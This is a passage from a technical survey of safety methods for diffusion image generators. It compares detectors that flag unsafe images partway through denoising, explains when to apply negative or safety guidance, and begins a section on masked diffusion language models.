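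*Explore or Converge?* (2026) avoids the problem by using a different reward function in each of three stages. The first stage omits the preference reward, on the grounds that the link between a step and the final score is too weak there, and instead rewards leaving the high-noise region quickly. This precaution is reasonable when a scorer has to judge unfinished images. ReCAST can use preference rewards from the first step because it scores only finished images.

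## Detecting unsafe images before they are finished

Most image services check the prompt with a text filter before generation and the finished picture with an image classifier. Unusual wording can get a request past the filter, and the classifier acts only after the service has run every denoising step. A detector that runs during generation can stop an unsafe image partway. Its designer has to decide which signal to use, at which step to check it, how to train the classifier and what to do when it flags an image.

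### Which signal to use

The obvious signal to check is an early version of the picture. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies the clean-image prediction in its latent form, without decoding it. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the noisy latent. A linear map turns this latent into a small, blurry picture in 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the normal decoder. A filter then removes the high spatial frequencies, where noise hides the image longest.

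Other systems use the network's internal activity. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes a detector that takes features from near the end of the U-Net, the type of network used in Stable Diffusion up to SDXL. The U-Net's attention layers already match words to regions of the image. Wukong reuses those layers' weights with seven words for unsafe categories, such as "violence", and collects the features of the regions that match.

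*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces In-Generation Detection (IGD), which feeds the noise that the network predicts at a single step into a small five-layer classifier. CSTI, from October 2026, relies on classifier-free guidance running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the activations of one run from those of the other and keeps two statistics per channel, the mean and the root mean square. A model that generates without guidance, as many few-step models do, would need an extra run.

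| System | Signal | Generators | Source of the labels | Checked at | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | predicted noise | SD 1.5 | type of prompt | step 5 of 50 | 92.45% average accuracy |
| Wukong | U-Net features | SDXL | finished images | step 10 | 86–95% accuracy on three data sets |
| CSTI | prompted minus unprompted activations | SD 1.4, SD 1.5, SDXL, SD 3.5 Medium, Z-Image | type of prompt | steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | 92–96% detection with 5% false alarms |
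| FlowGuard | decoded, filtered noisy latent | nine, five of them used in training | finished images | step 20 of 50 | 86–91% accuracy on the five, 74–89% on the others |
| InGuard | clean-image prediction, as a latent | five current models | finished images | 44–50% of the steps | F1 0.3–1.7 points below a check of the finished image |

F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. These results come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Li, Wu and colleagues reran IGD and Wukong on their own tests. With false alarms fixed at 5%, CSTI detected an average of 94.5% of unsafe prompts across the five generators, compared with about 83% for IGD and about 81% for Wukong. However, CSTI's developers ran this comparison, and its labels depend on the type of prompt, which matters a great deal.

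### Which step to check

IGD's "timestep 5" is ambiguous, but the paper's discussion indicates that it is the fifth step from the start, at σ ≈ 0.89 on Stable Diffusion's standard schedule. The equations count down towards the finished image, which would put timestep 5 near the end of the run. But the discussion describes timestep 50 as "later" and explains the choice of 5 as a way to act before the image has substantially formed.

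Yang, Shi and colleagues also trained the classifier at other steps and tested it on ordinary unsafe prompts, without the disguised ones that help raise the headline average:

| Step of 50 | Approximate σ | Accuracy | False alarms when detecting 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 91.0% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 84.5% | 35% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 80.8% | 54% |
| 25 | 0.62 | 84.0% | 42% |
| 35 | 0.45 | 87.6% | 30% |
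| 50 | 0.04 | 90.3% | 21% |

Accuracy falls by ten points between steps 5 and 15 and takes the rest of the run to recover. If the classifier relied on the forming picture, its accuracy should improve as the picture gets clearer. The dip is a first hint that the classifier relies on something else at step 5, though it could have another cause, since the classifier's input is predicted noise rather than a picture.

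Detection from image-like signals improves as generation proceeds, as expected. FlowGuard's F1 rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to about 0.95 near the end. InGuard's detector was informative after one step and improved with more steps. On Z-Image-Turbo, a nine-step model, it reached an average F1 of 92.87% after four steps, compared with 93.13% for a similar classifier on finished images.

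Wukong's AUC was above 0.7 after one step and peaked within the first ten steps. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random unsafe case a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt described a girl covered in blood for the first step and a dog on grass for the rest, but the final image still contained blood. This is only one image, and most attributes in prompt-switching experiments are fixed much later.

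CSTI detected 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts from the fifth step alone, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Waiting until step 15 and combining all three checkpoints raised the overall detection rate to 94.5%. Combining them helped more with false alarms. When Li, Wu and colleagues set each threshold on separate harmless prompts, as a real service would, the single checkpoints falsely flagged 10–16% of harmless test prompts and the combination flagged 4.2%.

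FlowGuard takes the highest score over the chosen steps, so one suspicious step is enough to raise an alarm. This is different from combining the checkpoints into one decision. With a fixed threshold, each additional check can add false alarms but can't remove any.

A later check also saves less computation. Stopping at step 5 of 50 avoids 90% of the denoising, stopping at step 15 avoids 70%, and InGuard's halfway check avoids 50–56%. CSTI saved 61–72% of the time on each image it stopped. With Wukong, an image stopped at step 10 took 1.9 seconds. The Wukong paper compares this with over ten seconds to generate and then filter an image, but the component times it reports add up to only 7.9 seconds for a 50-step image before filtering.

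Step numbers need converting to noise levels here too, because step 15 of 50 is σ ≈ 0.77 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but about 0.89 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the usual shift of 3. Small figures in the background may need a later check than portraits do.

### How to train the classifier

The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which CSTI fits to 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones. It did better on average than the more complex classifiers the team tried. Classifiers that work on pictures need more preparation. Wang and colleagues first trained theirs on latents of ordinary photographs to imitate a standard image network, which takes little compute because no images have to be generated. This pretraining raised F1 by 3.55 points when they used 5,000 safety-labelled examples from Z-Image-Turbo, but by only 0.82 points when they used 50,000.

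FlowGuard's training begins with nearly finished images and gradually moves to noisier ones. A version trained without this progression reached its highest F1, 0.78, around steps 20–25 of generation. Its F1 fell to 0.67 by the end, when the images are clearest.

The threshold matters as much as the classifier. A three-layer version of IGD had an accuracy of 50.15%, no better than guessing, but its AUC was 0.96, so it ranked prompts well and its threshold was in the wrong place. With thresholds set to detect 95% of unsafe prompts, the three-layer version had a false alarm rate of 16%, compared with 26% for the five-layer version the team chose.

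CSTI sets its threshold from the scores of 200 harmless prompts. In theory, this keeps the false alarm rate at or below a chosen limit of 7.5% if future harmless prompts resemble those 200. The false alarm rates at the single checkpoints exceeded that limit, so the test prompts probably differed too much from the original 200. A service should calibrate on its own traffic and recalibrate when that traffic changes.

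The labels determine what the classifier learns to predict. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network on predictions of the clean latent to reproduce the scores that two existing safety checkers gave the decoded previews. The network learns to judge whether the current preview looks unsafe, and it also learns any mistakes the checkers make on blurred pictures. FlowGuard, InGuard and Wukong label each run by its finished image, so their classifiers learn to predict whether that image will be unsafe.

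### Detecting the request or the picture

IGD's training labels depend only on where each prompt came from. Half of the 2,800 prompts came from I2P, a collection associated with seven kinds of unsafe content, and the other half were captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Every I2P prompt counted as unsafe, whatever image it produced. Since the seed doesn't affect these labels, training doesn't push the classifier to learn anything about the particular picture that is forming. The classifier may instead learn differences in subject or style between the two collections. However, it reached 89.7% on toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan. An earlier study had selected those prompts partly for their similarity to COCO captions, so sentence style alone can't explain the result.

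Prompt labels often don't match the images. When Liu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, 83% of I2P prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 32% of the images were unsafe. A perfect detector of unsafe images would therefore agree with the prompt labels on about 32% of I2P prompts and nearly all COCO captions, for an accuracy of roughly 66%. IGD's 91% on the same kind of test is a good result for detecting unsafe requests, but a detector of unsafe images should score closer to 66%.

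The same applies to CSTI, because both of its network runs start from the same noisy state, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what the state contributes while keeping what the prompt adds. Li, Wu and colleagues say they want to stop risky inputs whether or not an attack succeeds. On Z-Image, CSTI caught 92.9% of the prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a set of disguised requests for nudity. Wang and colleagues found that MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornographic images only 11% of the time on the related model Z-Image-Turbo. If the rates are similar on both models, nearly nine in ten of the prompts CSTI caught would have produced harmless images.

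Some services may want a detector of unsafe requests, but such a detector doesn't need to wait for step 5 or 15. Wang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on embeddings from the generator's text encoder, which are available before the first step. On a test set full of risky prompts, it flagged 95–99% of the requests that led to unsafe images, but also 35–47% of those that led to safe ones. IGD's advantage over such a filter is in handling disguised prompts. Their text embeddings look unusual, but their predicted noise was much like that of plain unsafe prompts.

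To find out whether a detector responds to the picture, the prompt has to stay the same while the outcome varies:

1. Choose a borderline prompt that gives unsafe images for roughly half of all seeds. Keep it out of the training data.
2. Generate 200 images from it with different seeds, and save the detector's score at every step of interest.
3. Label the finished images without looking at the scores.
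4. Calculate the AUC within this prompt, and repeat with other prompts.

A detector that depends only on the prompt gives all 200 runs the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe images, chance can move the estimate by about 0.08 either way. Averaging over 20 such prompts reduces that to about 0.02. A text-only classifier trained on the same image labels is a useful control because it shows how much of a detector's ordinary AUC the prompt can explain.

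Liu and colleagues' data come closest to allowing this test. The dataset has 7,640 prompts with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o-mini labelled all 76,400 finished images. One prompt about a hand on bare skin produced a safe image with seed 0 and a sexual one with seed 1. But the published scores pool all the prompts and use only one seed for each.

About 54% of the data set's images are unsafe. If the pooled test set also contains an equal number of COCO captions, as the training set does, a detector could reach an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 77% without using the picture, just by identifying which collection each prompt came from. Wukong scored 0.955 and 94.5%, so it must use more than that. The extra information could come from the picture or from finer differences between prompts, since some prompts are much more likely than others to produce unsafe images.

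InGuard also takes its labels from finished images, but it generated every image with seed 42. With the seed fixed, the prompt alone determines the image and its label, so these data can't separate the two explanations either. They also don't show how well the detector works with other seeds. FlowGuard is the least affected by this problem of the five, since its classifier receives only a rough picture, but an unfinished picture could still show the subject of the prompt without showing whether the result will be explicit.

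### Moving a detector to another generator

Latents from different autoencoders have different shapes and meanings, and internal activations differ even more. Li, Wu and colleagues fit a separate CSTI detector for every generator and type of content, and InGuard's classifiers are also specific to each model. A signal that works well on one architecture may work less well on another. In the CSTI team's tests, IGD detected 91% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 76% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

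FlowGuard is the exception, because its pictures have the same format for every generator. To add a model, Yang, Pan and colleagues keep the same classifier and fit only a new linear map, using pairs of latents and decoded images without safety labels. As few as 100 pairs gave recognisable pictures.

The detector's average accuracy on human-labelled images was 88% for the five generators used in training and 82% for the four new ones. However, it missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It missed only 12% of those from Stable Diffusion 3, a close relative of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that was included in training. Training on one generator therefore doesn't ensure that the detector works well on a close relative, so it needs to be tested on labelled images from each new generator before anyone relies on it. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed images,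 but it would also cause more false alarms.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

Most of these tests use about as many unsafe cases as safe ones, but ordinary traffic may contain very few unsafe ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% would produce unsafe images. Its detector checks at step 5 of 50, catches 90% of the unsafe images and gives false alarms on 8% of the harmless ones. It stops 90 of the 100 unsafe images but also 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 882 alarms, or about 10%, are correct.

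Each alarm avoids 45 steps, so the service saves 39,690 of 500,000 steps, or 8%. Nine-tenths of that saving comes from refusing 792 harmless requests. If each of those users tries again and gets an image, the extra 39,600 steps cancel nearly all of the saving.

The next table applies published rates to the same 10,000 requests to show the effect of rarity. It is not a ranking, because the tests behind the rates used different definitions of "unsafe".

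| Detector | Detection | False alarms | Total alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 8% | 882 | 10% |
| CSTI, average of five generators | 94.5% | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| InGuard's latent detector, Z-Image-Turbo | 95.6% | 9.4% | 1,026 | 9% |
| IGD, ordinary prompts | 95% | 26% | 2,681 | 4% |

If half of the requests were unsafe, 92% of the alarms from the detector in the worked example would be correct, and it would save 44% of the computation. Early stopping therefore makes most sense where unsafe requests are common, for example during an attack. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% before even half of the alarms were correct. CSTI's 300 harmless test prompts are too few to measure such a low rate precisely.

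Detectors are likely to wrongly block harmless requests most often when they resemble unsafe ones, as some medical or artistic requests do. Li, Wu and colleagues tested detectors on 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, after adapting the trainable detectors with 200 similar examples. CSTI blocked 5.3% of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while IGD blocked about 16% on both and Wukong blocked 18–20%.

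When an image is flagged, a service can steer it towards safe content, as Han and Lee do, or check it again later instead of stopping immediately. Suppose a second check halfway through the run examines only the 882 flagged images and confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 8% of the false ones. If the two checks make independent errors, about 149 alarms remain, and 57% of them are correct. The service now saves less than 1% of its computation, but it refuses 63 harmless requests instead of 792.

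InGuard also works in layers. It blocks the most explicit prompts, modifies the embeddings of moderately risky ones, and runs the latent detector on everything that reaches generation. On the team's own benchmark, where about half of the requests give unsafe images without protection, 97.9–98.8% of requests ended in a safe image or a refusal. A text filter combined with a finished-image classifier did about as well (97.0–98.8%), but it blocked 9.3–10.6% of harmless requests, while InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6–4.5%. InGuard's rate for Z-Image-Turbo, 2.6%, is lower than the 9.4% for the latent detector alone, so the two rates presumably count different sets of harmless requests.

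InGuard has no check after the halfway point. A service with stricter requirements should also check the finished image, which contains late details and small figures that an early signal can miss. In the worked example, ten unsafe images pass the early check. A final classifier that catches 95% of unsafe images would reduce that to fewer than one if its errors were independent of the first detector's. They probably aren't, since small or partly hidden figures are difficult for both. Adding a final check also allows the early threshold to be set to stop only the clearest cases, because the final classifier will check the rest.

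## Choosing when to steer an image away from harmful content

When a detector raises an alarm, a service can change the image's course instead of stopping it. The usual tool is negative guidance, which subtracts the direction of an unwanted concept at each step. Let v_g be the ordinary guided prediction and v_h the prediction for a prompt h that describes the unwanted content. The sampler then uses

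v′ = v_g − s(v_h − v_∅)

where s is the strength. The model needs no retraining, but someone has to decide when the guidance applies. If it starts too early, it can rearrange a harmless scene on the basis of very blurry predictions. If it starts too late, the content may already be in place.

### The delayed start of Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) in 2022. It sets s separately for each element of the latent and guides only where the prompt is pulling the image towards the unwanted concept. Guidance starts after a warm-up period so that the composition can form undisturbed. This period lasts 15 steps in the Weak preset, 10 in Medium, 7 in Strong and 0 in Max. In a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion, Weak therefore starts guiding at σ ≈ 0.77.

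*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested the presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,000 disguised requests for nudity from MMA-Diffusion. A vision-language model judged 73.0% of the images from Weak to be full violations, compared with 63.8% without any protection and 46.1% with Max. Max also changed ordinary images more, with an FID of 18.46 against the unprotected model's images, compared with 11.09 for Weak. The presets differ in strength as well as in when they start, so these results don't show how much Max's earlier start contributed.

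### One trajectory, guided at different times

A toy example shows the errors separately. Suppose an image is a single number, the harmful image is −1, the harmless one is +1, and both are equally common. A deterministic sampler takes five steps from a starting value of −0.5. The prediction for the unwanted content is always −1, so in terms of clean-image predictions the rule becomes

x̂′ = x̂_0 + s(x̂_0 + 1)

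The table uses s = 0.5. Arrows show the prediction before and after guidance.

| σ | No guidance | Guided from the start | Guided from σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | −0.09 → 0.36 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.35 | −0.15 → 0.28 | −0.35 → −0.03 |
| 0.4 | −0.85 | 0.01 → 0.51 | −0.70 → −0.55 |
| 0.2 | −1.00 | 1.00 → 2.00 | −1.00 → −1.00 |
| Result | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

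The late start fails because the model's own prediction soon approaches −1. Subtracting the unwanted prediction from it then leaves almost no difference to steer the image with.

If guidance stays on from the first step to the last, the run reaches the harmless side but overshoots to 2.00, which is not an image the model would normally produce. Switching the guidance off before the last step gives 1.00. Switching it off after two steps is too soon, because the state is still at −0.14 and the remaining steps return it to −1.

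A run that starts at +0.5 needs no guidance, but constant guidance pushes it to 2.00 as well. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the basic flaw of constant guidance, which can push hardest when the image is furthest from the unwanted content.

### A strength that follows the risk

The right strength follows from what a clean-image prediction is. Let p be the probability that the current state came from a harmful image. The ordinary prediction is then an average, x̂_0 = p·x̂_h + (1 − p)·x̂_safe, and solving for the safe part gives

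x̂_safe = x̂_0 + (p/(1 − p))(x̂_0 − x̂_h)

The strength should therefore equal the odds that the image is harmful. With this strength, an ideal sampler would remove the harmful images from the model's output and keep the rest in their original proportions. In the unguided run above, the strength would be 1, 1.3, 2.1, 13 and finally about 22 billion. Steering the image away from harmful content this late is possible in theory, but no real network predicts accurately enough for a correction that large.

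*Training-Free Safe Denoisers* (2025) introduced Safe Denoiser, a method based on this formula. It estimates x̂_h from a collection of unsafe pictures, giving more weight to those closest to the current prediction, and steers more strongly as the prediction approaches them. For images, it acts only in the first 22% of the steps, or above σ ≈ 0.82 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. According to *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), it acts only then because early steps set the coarse structure and the aim is to prevent globally harmful content, not to correct details.

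Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, estimates p during the run instead. After each step, it measures the new state's distance d_0 from the ordinary model's prediction of that state and its distance d_h from the prediction for the unwanted class:

log p_new = log p_old − (d_h² − d_0²)/(2ν²)

Here ν is the standard deviation of the noise the sampler adds. If the state lands closer to the unwanted prediction, p rises. The ordinary model predicts every kind of image fairly well, so the raw estimate of p falls much more easily than it rises. The researchers compensate by shrinking the changes, adding a small upward bias and keeping p within fixed limits.

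When single classes were removed from CIFAR-10 at high removal rates, the adaptive method had a better FID than constant negative guidance or SLD on all four classes shown, and it kept the remaining classes better balanced. On Stable Diffusion 2, the negative prompt "an egg" removed the egg from an English breakfast. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, the guidance strength fell to zero, while constant guidance still altered the picture. The Stable Diffusion test covered only five prompts and did not measure how reliably the unwanted objects disappeared.

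*Signed Rectified Flow* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives a guidance strength of the same form from the ratio between the densities of unwanted and wanted images. It proves, under regularity conditions, that with this strength almost no run enters a region where the weighted unwanted density exceeds the wanted density. In two-dimensional tests, weak constant guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters and strong constant guidance pushed them into nearly empty regions, while the adaptive version avoided both problems.

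Koulischer and colleagues expect the odds that an image will be harmful, and therefore the guidance, to be small at first. This is right for ordinary prompts: if 1% of a prompt's images are harmful, the odds begin at 0.01, and the rule calls for waiting. But for 96% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces images that a detector flags as nude, so the odds begin at about 25, and the same rule calls for steering from the start.

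### The argument for an early window

Safety-Guided Flow also pushes the clean-image prediction away from nearby unsafe examples, but Kim and colleagues add an argument about when to do it. Let h be a safety margin, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, with h_0 its starting value. Near the boundary, they assume that guidance of strength λ raises h at a rate of at least μλ, and that the model's own movement changes h at a rate of at most L|h|. Their bound on the margin at a chosen deadline is

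h ≥ G(0)·h_0 + μ∫G(u)λ(u)du

where u is the time since the start and G(u) is the exponential of L accumulated from u to the deadline. G is largest at the start, so the same amount of guidance counts for more if it comes early. Once the margin is large enough, the guidance can stop, provided that the unguided model would keep a safe state safe.

The argument depends on the model amplifying small pushes. But the stated assumption also allows the model to drift back towards the boundary from the safe side, in which case early pushes would fade. Pushes made before the valley splits also fade in Raya and Ambrogioni's landscape. The theorem therefore supports guiding around the time the choice is made, but it does not show that the first step is best.

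The ablation is more direct evidence. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and colleagues lengthened the guidance window with the same strength at every step, lengthened it with the same total guidance, and moved a window of fixed length. Nudity was lowest when guidance covered the first 20% or 40% of the steps (σ above about 0.84 or 0.70). It rose as the window extended or moved later, on all three sets of prompts.

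Moving the window is the cleanest test because its length and strength stay constant. The theory does not explain the first result, in which additional late guidance came with more nudity when at worst it should have had no effect. The ablation also used 20 times the strength of the main experiments (0.03 against 0.0015), which could have made side effects worse.

Late guidance reduced image quality in other tests by the same team, which used Stable Diffusion 3 with ordinary photographs as the examples to avoid. FID (lower is better) was 29.77 without guidance, 36.81 with guidance throughout and 31.81 when guidance stopped at 0.78 on the time axis. CLIPScore (higher is better) was 31.50, 30.47 and 30.78, respectively.

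### Starting when a threshold is crossed

The method that Kil and colleagues propose sets the starting time separately for each image. At every step it calculates

alignment = cos(v_c − v_∅, v_h − v_∅)

which shows whether the user's prompt c and the harmful concept h are pulling in the same direction. Guidance starts when the alignment passes a threshold and then stays on until the end. Without this rule, successful guidance could lower the alignment and switch itself off too soon.

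The guidance is also more specific than in earlier methods. It divides a concept such as sexual content into families, finds the regions of the image that match each family, and adds s(v_safe − v_harm) there. The safe prediction, v_safe, comes from a paired alternative such as "clothed person". Using this pair may make late guidance more effective, because the two predictions can still differ after the harmful content is fixed. In the toy example, the difference would always be 2.

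Kil and colleagues tested the trigger by removing it, so that guidance ran at every step. Across seven kinds of harmful content, the average safety rate fell from 73.6% to 63.8%, and CLIPScore fell from 0.255 to 0.240. The safety rate counts irrelevant images as failures, so some of the drop may come from ruined images rather than harmful ones. The trigger also leaves some images unguided, and this test can't separate the benefit of that from the benefit of waiting to guide the others.

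The next table combines their results with those of Kim and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE moves the prompt's embedding away from unsafe words. NudeNet is a nudity detector, and "judge" means the rate of full violations found by the vision-language model. Ring-A-Bell is a set of 79 adversarial prompts.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell: NudeNet | Ring-A-Bell: judge | MMA-Diffusion: NudeNet | MMA-Diffusion: judge | FID | CLIP |
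|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 50.6% | 96.2% | 63.8% | – | 0.268 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 11.4% | 60.1% | 20.2% | 8.96 | 0.264 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 12.7% | 46.9% | 23.7% | 7.44 | 0.264 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 7.6% | 42.3% | 18.6% | 7.83 | 0.259 |
| Kil and colleagues | – | 2.5% | – | 15.4% | 6.31 | 0.263 |

Adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE more than halves the harm rate on Ring-A-Bell as measured by NudeNet, but doesn't improve it as measured by the judge. A likely reason is that both Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow steer away from 515 pictures selected for high NudeNet scores, using the same 0.6 cutoff as the evaluation. These figures also leave out partial violations, which the judge puts in a separate category. The judge's labels matched those of human raters on 93% of sexual images.

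The samples are also small. Safety-Guided Flow's 5.1% is four of 79 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 12%.

### Holding back guidance near a memorised image

Delaying ordinary guidance is useful when that guidance causes the problem. Some prompts make a model reproduce a training image almost exactly. *Classifier-Free Guidance Inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain et al., 2024) argues that such a run enters an attraction basin, a region of states from which denoising leads to the memorised image. According to the paper, classifier-free guidance inside the basin makes the pull toward that image stronger because it amplifies the prompt. The proposed method therefore leaves this guidance off until the run reaches a transition point outside the basin, then switches it on so that the image still follows the prompt.

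Kim and colleagues reduced memorisation with early guidance, which may seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it copied its training images, then used those images as the examples to avoid:

| Guidance away from the training images | Similarity to training images (95th percentile) | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| Throughout | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |
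| Early steps only | 0.328 | 32.44 | 30.93 |

The two approaches are compatible because both weaken the pull towards the memorised image during the early steps. Jain and colleagues withhold a force that pulls towards it, while Kim and colleagues add one that pushes away from it. Stopping the repulsion early kept most of the reduction in copying and greatly improved FID, although CLIPScore fell slightly further.

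### When the model takes only a few steps

A window above σ = 0.84 covers ten of 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A flow-matching model with four steps and a schedule shift of 3 makes its predictions at σ = 1, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50, so only the first two fall inside that window. With two steps, only the prediction at σ = 1 does. A one-step model makes a single prediction, at σ = 1, so one can choose only how strongly to intervene and on what part of the computation.

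Small corrections don't have time to accumulate in such short runs. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, designed VESFlow for this case. A classifier g estimates the probability that the clean-image prediction is unsafe, and the method adds a multiple of

Δv = (σ/(1 − σ)) · ∇g(x̂_0)/(1 − g(x̂_0))

to the velocity. The first factor is 9 at σ = 0.9, 1 at σ = 0.5 and a third at σ = 0.25, so the correction is strongest near the noise. It would be infinite at σ = 1, and Choi and Yoon therefore cap it at either 50 or about 17.

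The infinity arises because the method uses the gradient with respect to the clean-image prediction, while the derivation requires the gradient with respect to the noisy state. Converting exactly between the two cancels the 1 − σ and leaves the covariance of the possible finished images, divided by σ. This is finite but still usually largest early in generation, when many finished images are possible. In the unguided toy run, the variance falls from 1 at the first step to 0.27 at σ = 0.4 and almost zero at σ = 0.2.

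Choi and Yoon tested VESFlow on a smaller version of FLUX.1 with eight steps and on a four-step MeanFlow model, which predicts the average velocity over each step. They used different classifiers for guidance and evaluation. Each harm rate is the share of images that the evaluating classifier flagged.

| Model and method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP |
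|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps: no protection | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 62.31 | 0.260 |
| FLUX: Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.22 | 0.258 |
| FLUX: VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 62.07 | 0.260 |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps: no protection | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 59.95 | 0.257 |
| MeanFlow: Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% | 60.50 | 0.256 |
| MeanFlow: VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 59.98 | 0.257 |

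Safety-Guided Flow had little effect here, even though Choi and Yoon retuned its window and strength. VESFlow removed much more nudity, but over 40% of the violence prompts still produced violent images. The quality scores are for harmless prompts, most of which probably bypass VESFlow because a text filter applies it only to prompts that resemble unsafe words. Without the filter, VESFlow's strongest setting raised FID on FLUX to 67.47 and lowered CLIPScore to 0.253.

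On FLUX, leaving the first step unguided raised the nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell from 26.6% to 58.2%, nearly the unprotected rate. On MeanFlow, it rose only from 15.2% to 26.6%, so guiding the other three steps could remove most of the nudity. How much the first step matters therefore depends on the model, even in short runs.

Other methods change the network's internal activity instead of correcting the trajectory. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) records how activations in the text part of FLUX.1-schnell differ between prompts with and without a concept, and subtracts that difference during generation. With four steps, nudity detections on the I2P prompts fell from 612 to 105, while CLIPScore and FID on ordinary captions hardly changed. A vector computed at the first step worked about as well as a separate one for each step, but the method applies the vector at all four steps,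 so this does not show that intervening once is enough. *VSF* flips the sign of the attention values that come from a negative prompt.

### Setting the start, stop and strength

Published settings transfer badly between models. For example, "stop at 0.78" means after 22% of the run if the number is the fraction of steps remaining. If it is a noise level on a model with a shift of 3, it means after 46%. A validation set gives more reliable values:

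1. Collect harmful requests, including disguised ones, harmless prompts that resemble them, and ordinary prompts. Set some of each aside for a final test.
2. Generate every image without guidance first and keep the seeds, so that each guided image has an unguided twin.
3. Decide on the highest acceptable harm rate and the largest acceptable loss of quality.
4. Guide at every step and increase the strength until the harm rate is acceptable. If the images fall apart first, the signal is unsuitable or needs a different target, such as a safe alternative.
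5. Move the stop earlier until harm begins to rise, then return to the last good setting.
6. Move the start later in the same way, one step at a time. If harmless prompts still change too much, add a trigger based on risk.
7. Readjust the strength for the chosen window. Then try a window of the same length a little earlier and a little later, with the same total guidance.
8. Evaluate the result on the reserved prompts with a classifier that played no part in the guidance. Count irrelevant or ruined pictures separately, because a simple nudity detector may pass them as safe.

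The procedure has to be repeated for each concept, sampler and number of steps. The pictures themselves often show which setting is wrong:

| What the images show | Likely error | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful content remains and the image barely differs from its unguided twin | Start too late, or strength too low | Double the strength; if little changes, start earlier |
| The content fades in the previews and then returns | Stop too early | Extend the window |
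| Harmless prompts give a different layout or different people | Start too early, or no trigger | Start later, or guide only when the risk is high |
| The layout is intact but colours are harsh or textures smeared | Stop too late | End the window sooner |
| Pictures are blank, abstract or off-topic | Strength too high | Reduce it, or steer towards a safe alternative |
| An unwanted object appears that the unguided twin lacks | Negative prompt active before the object could form, as in Ban and colleagues' glasses example | Start later |

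## Diffusion language models, where tokens are fixed in turn

In an image model, every number in the state changes a little at each step. A masked diffusion language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each position in its answer jumps from hidden to visible. During training, a program hides every token of a text with the same probability, and the network learns to predict the missing ones from the rest. The share of hidden positions takes the place of the noise level σ. Generation starts with the whole answer hidden. The basic sampler, which Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) describe in *DACA-GRPO*, then repeats three actions:

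1. The network reads the prompt and the partly hidden answer, and gives a probability for every possible token at each hidden position.
2. The sampler reveals a few positions, choosing those where the network is most confident.
3. It discards the predictions for the other positions, and the network predicts them again.

A revealed token never changes, so each token is fixed at an exact step, but there is no exact step at which the meaning of the answer is fixed. Most of the experiments below use LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, or Dream-7B, which began as a left-to-right language model.

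### One word that decides the answer

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a borderline request. It gives "Sure, I can help with that" a probability of 60% and "Sorry, I cannot help with that" a probability of 40%. Four of the six words are the same in both, so the model gives each of them a probability of 100% and the sampler reveals them first.

| Step | Words revealed | Chance of a refusal |
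|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 40% |
| 1 | "I", "help" | 40% |
| 2 | "with", "that" | 40% |
| 3 | "Sorry" | 100% |
| 4 | "cannot" | 100% |

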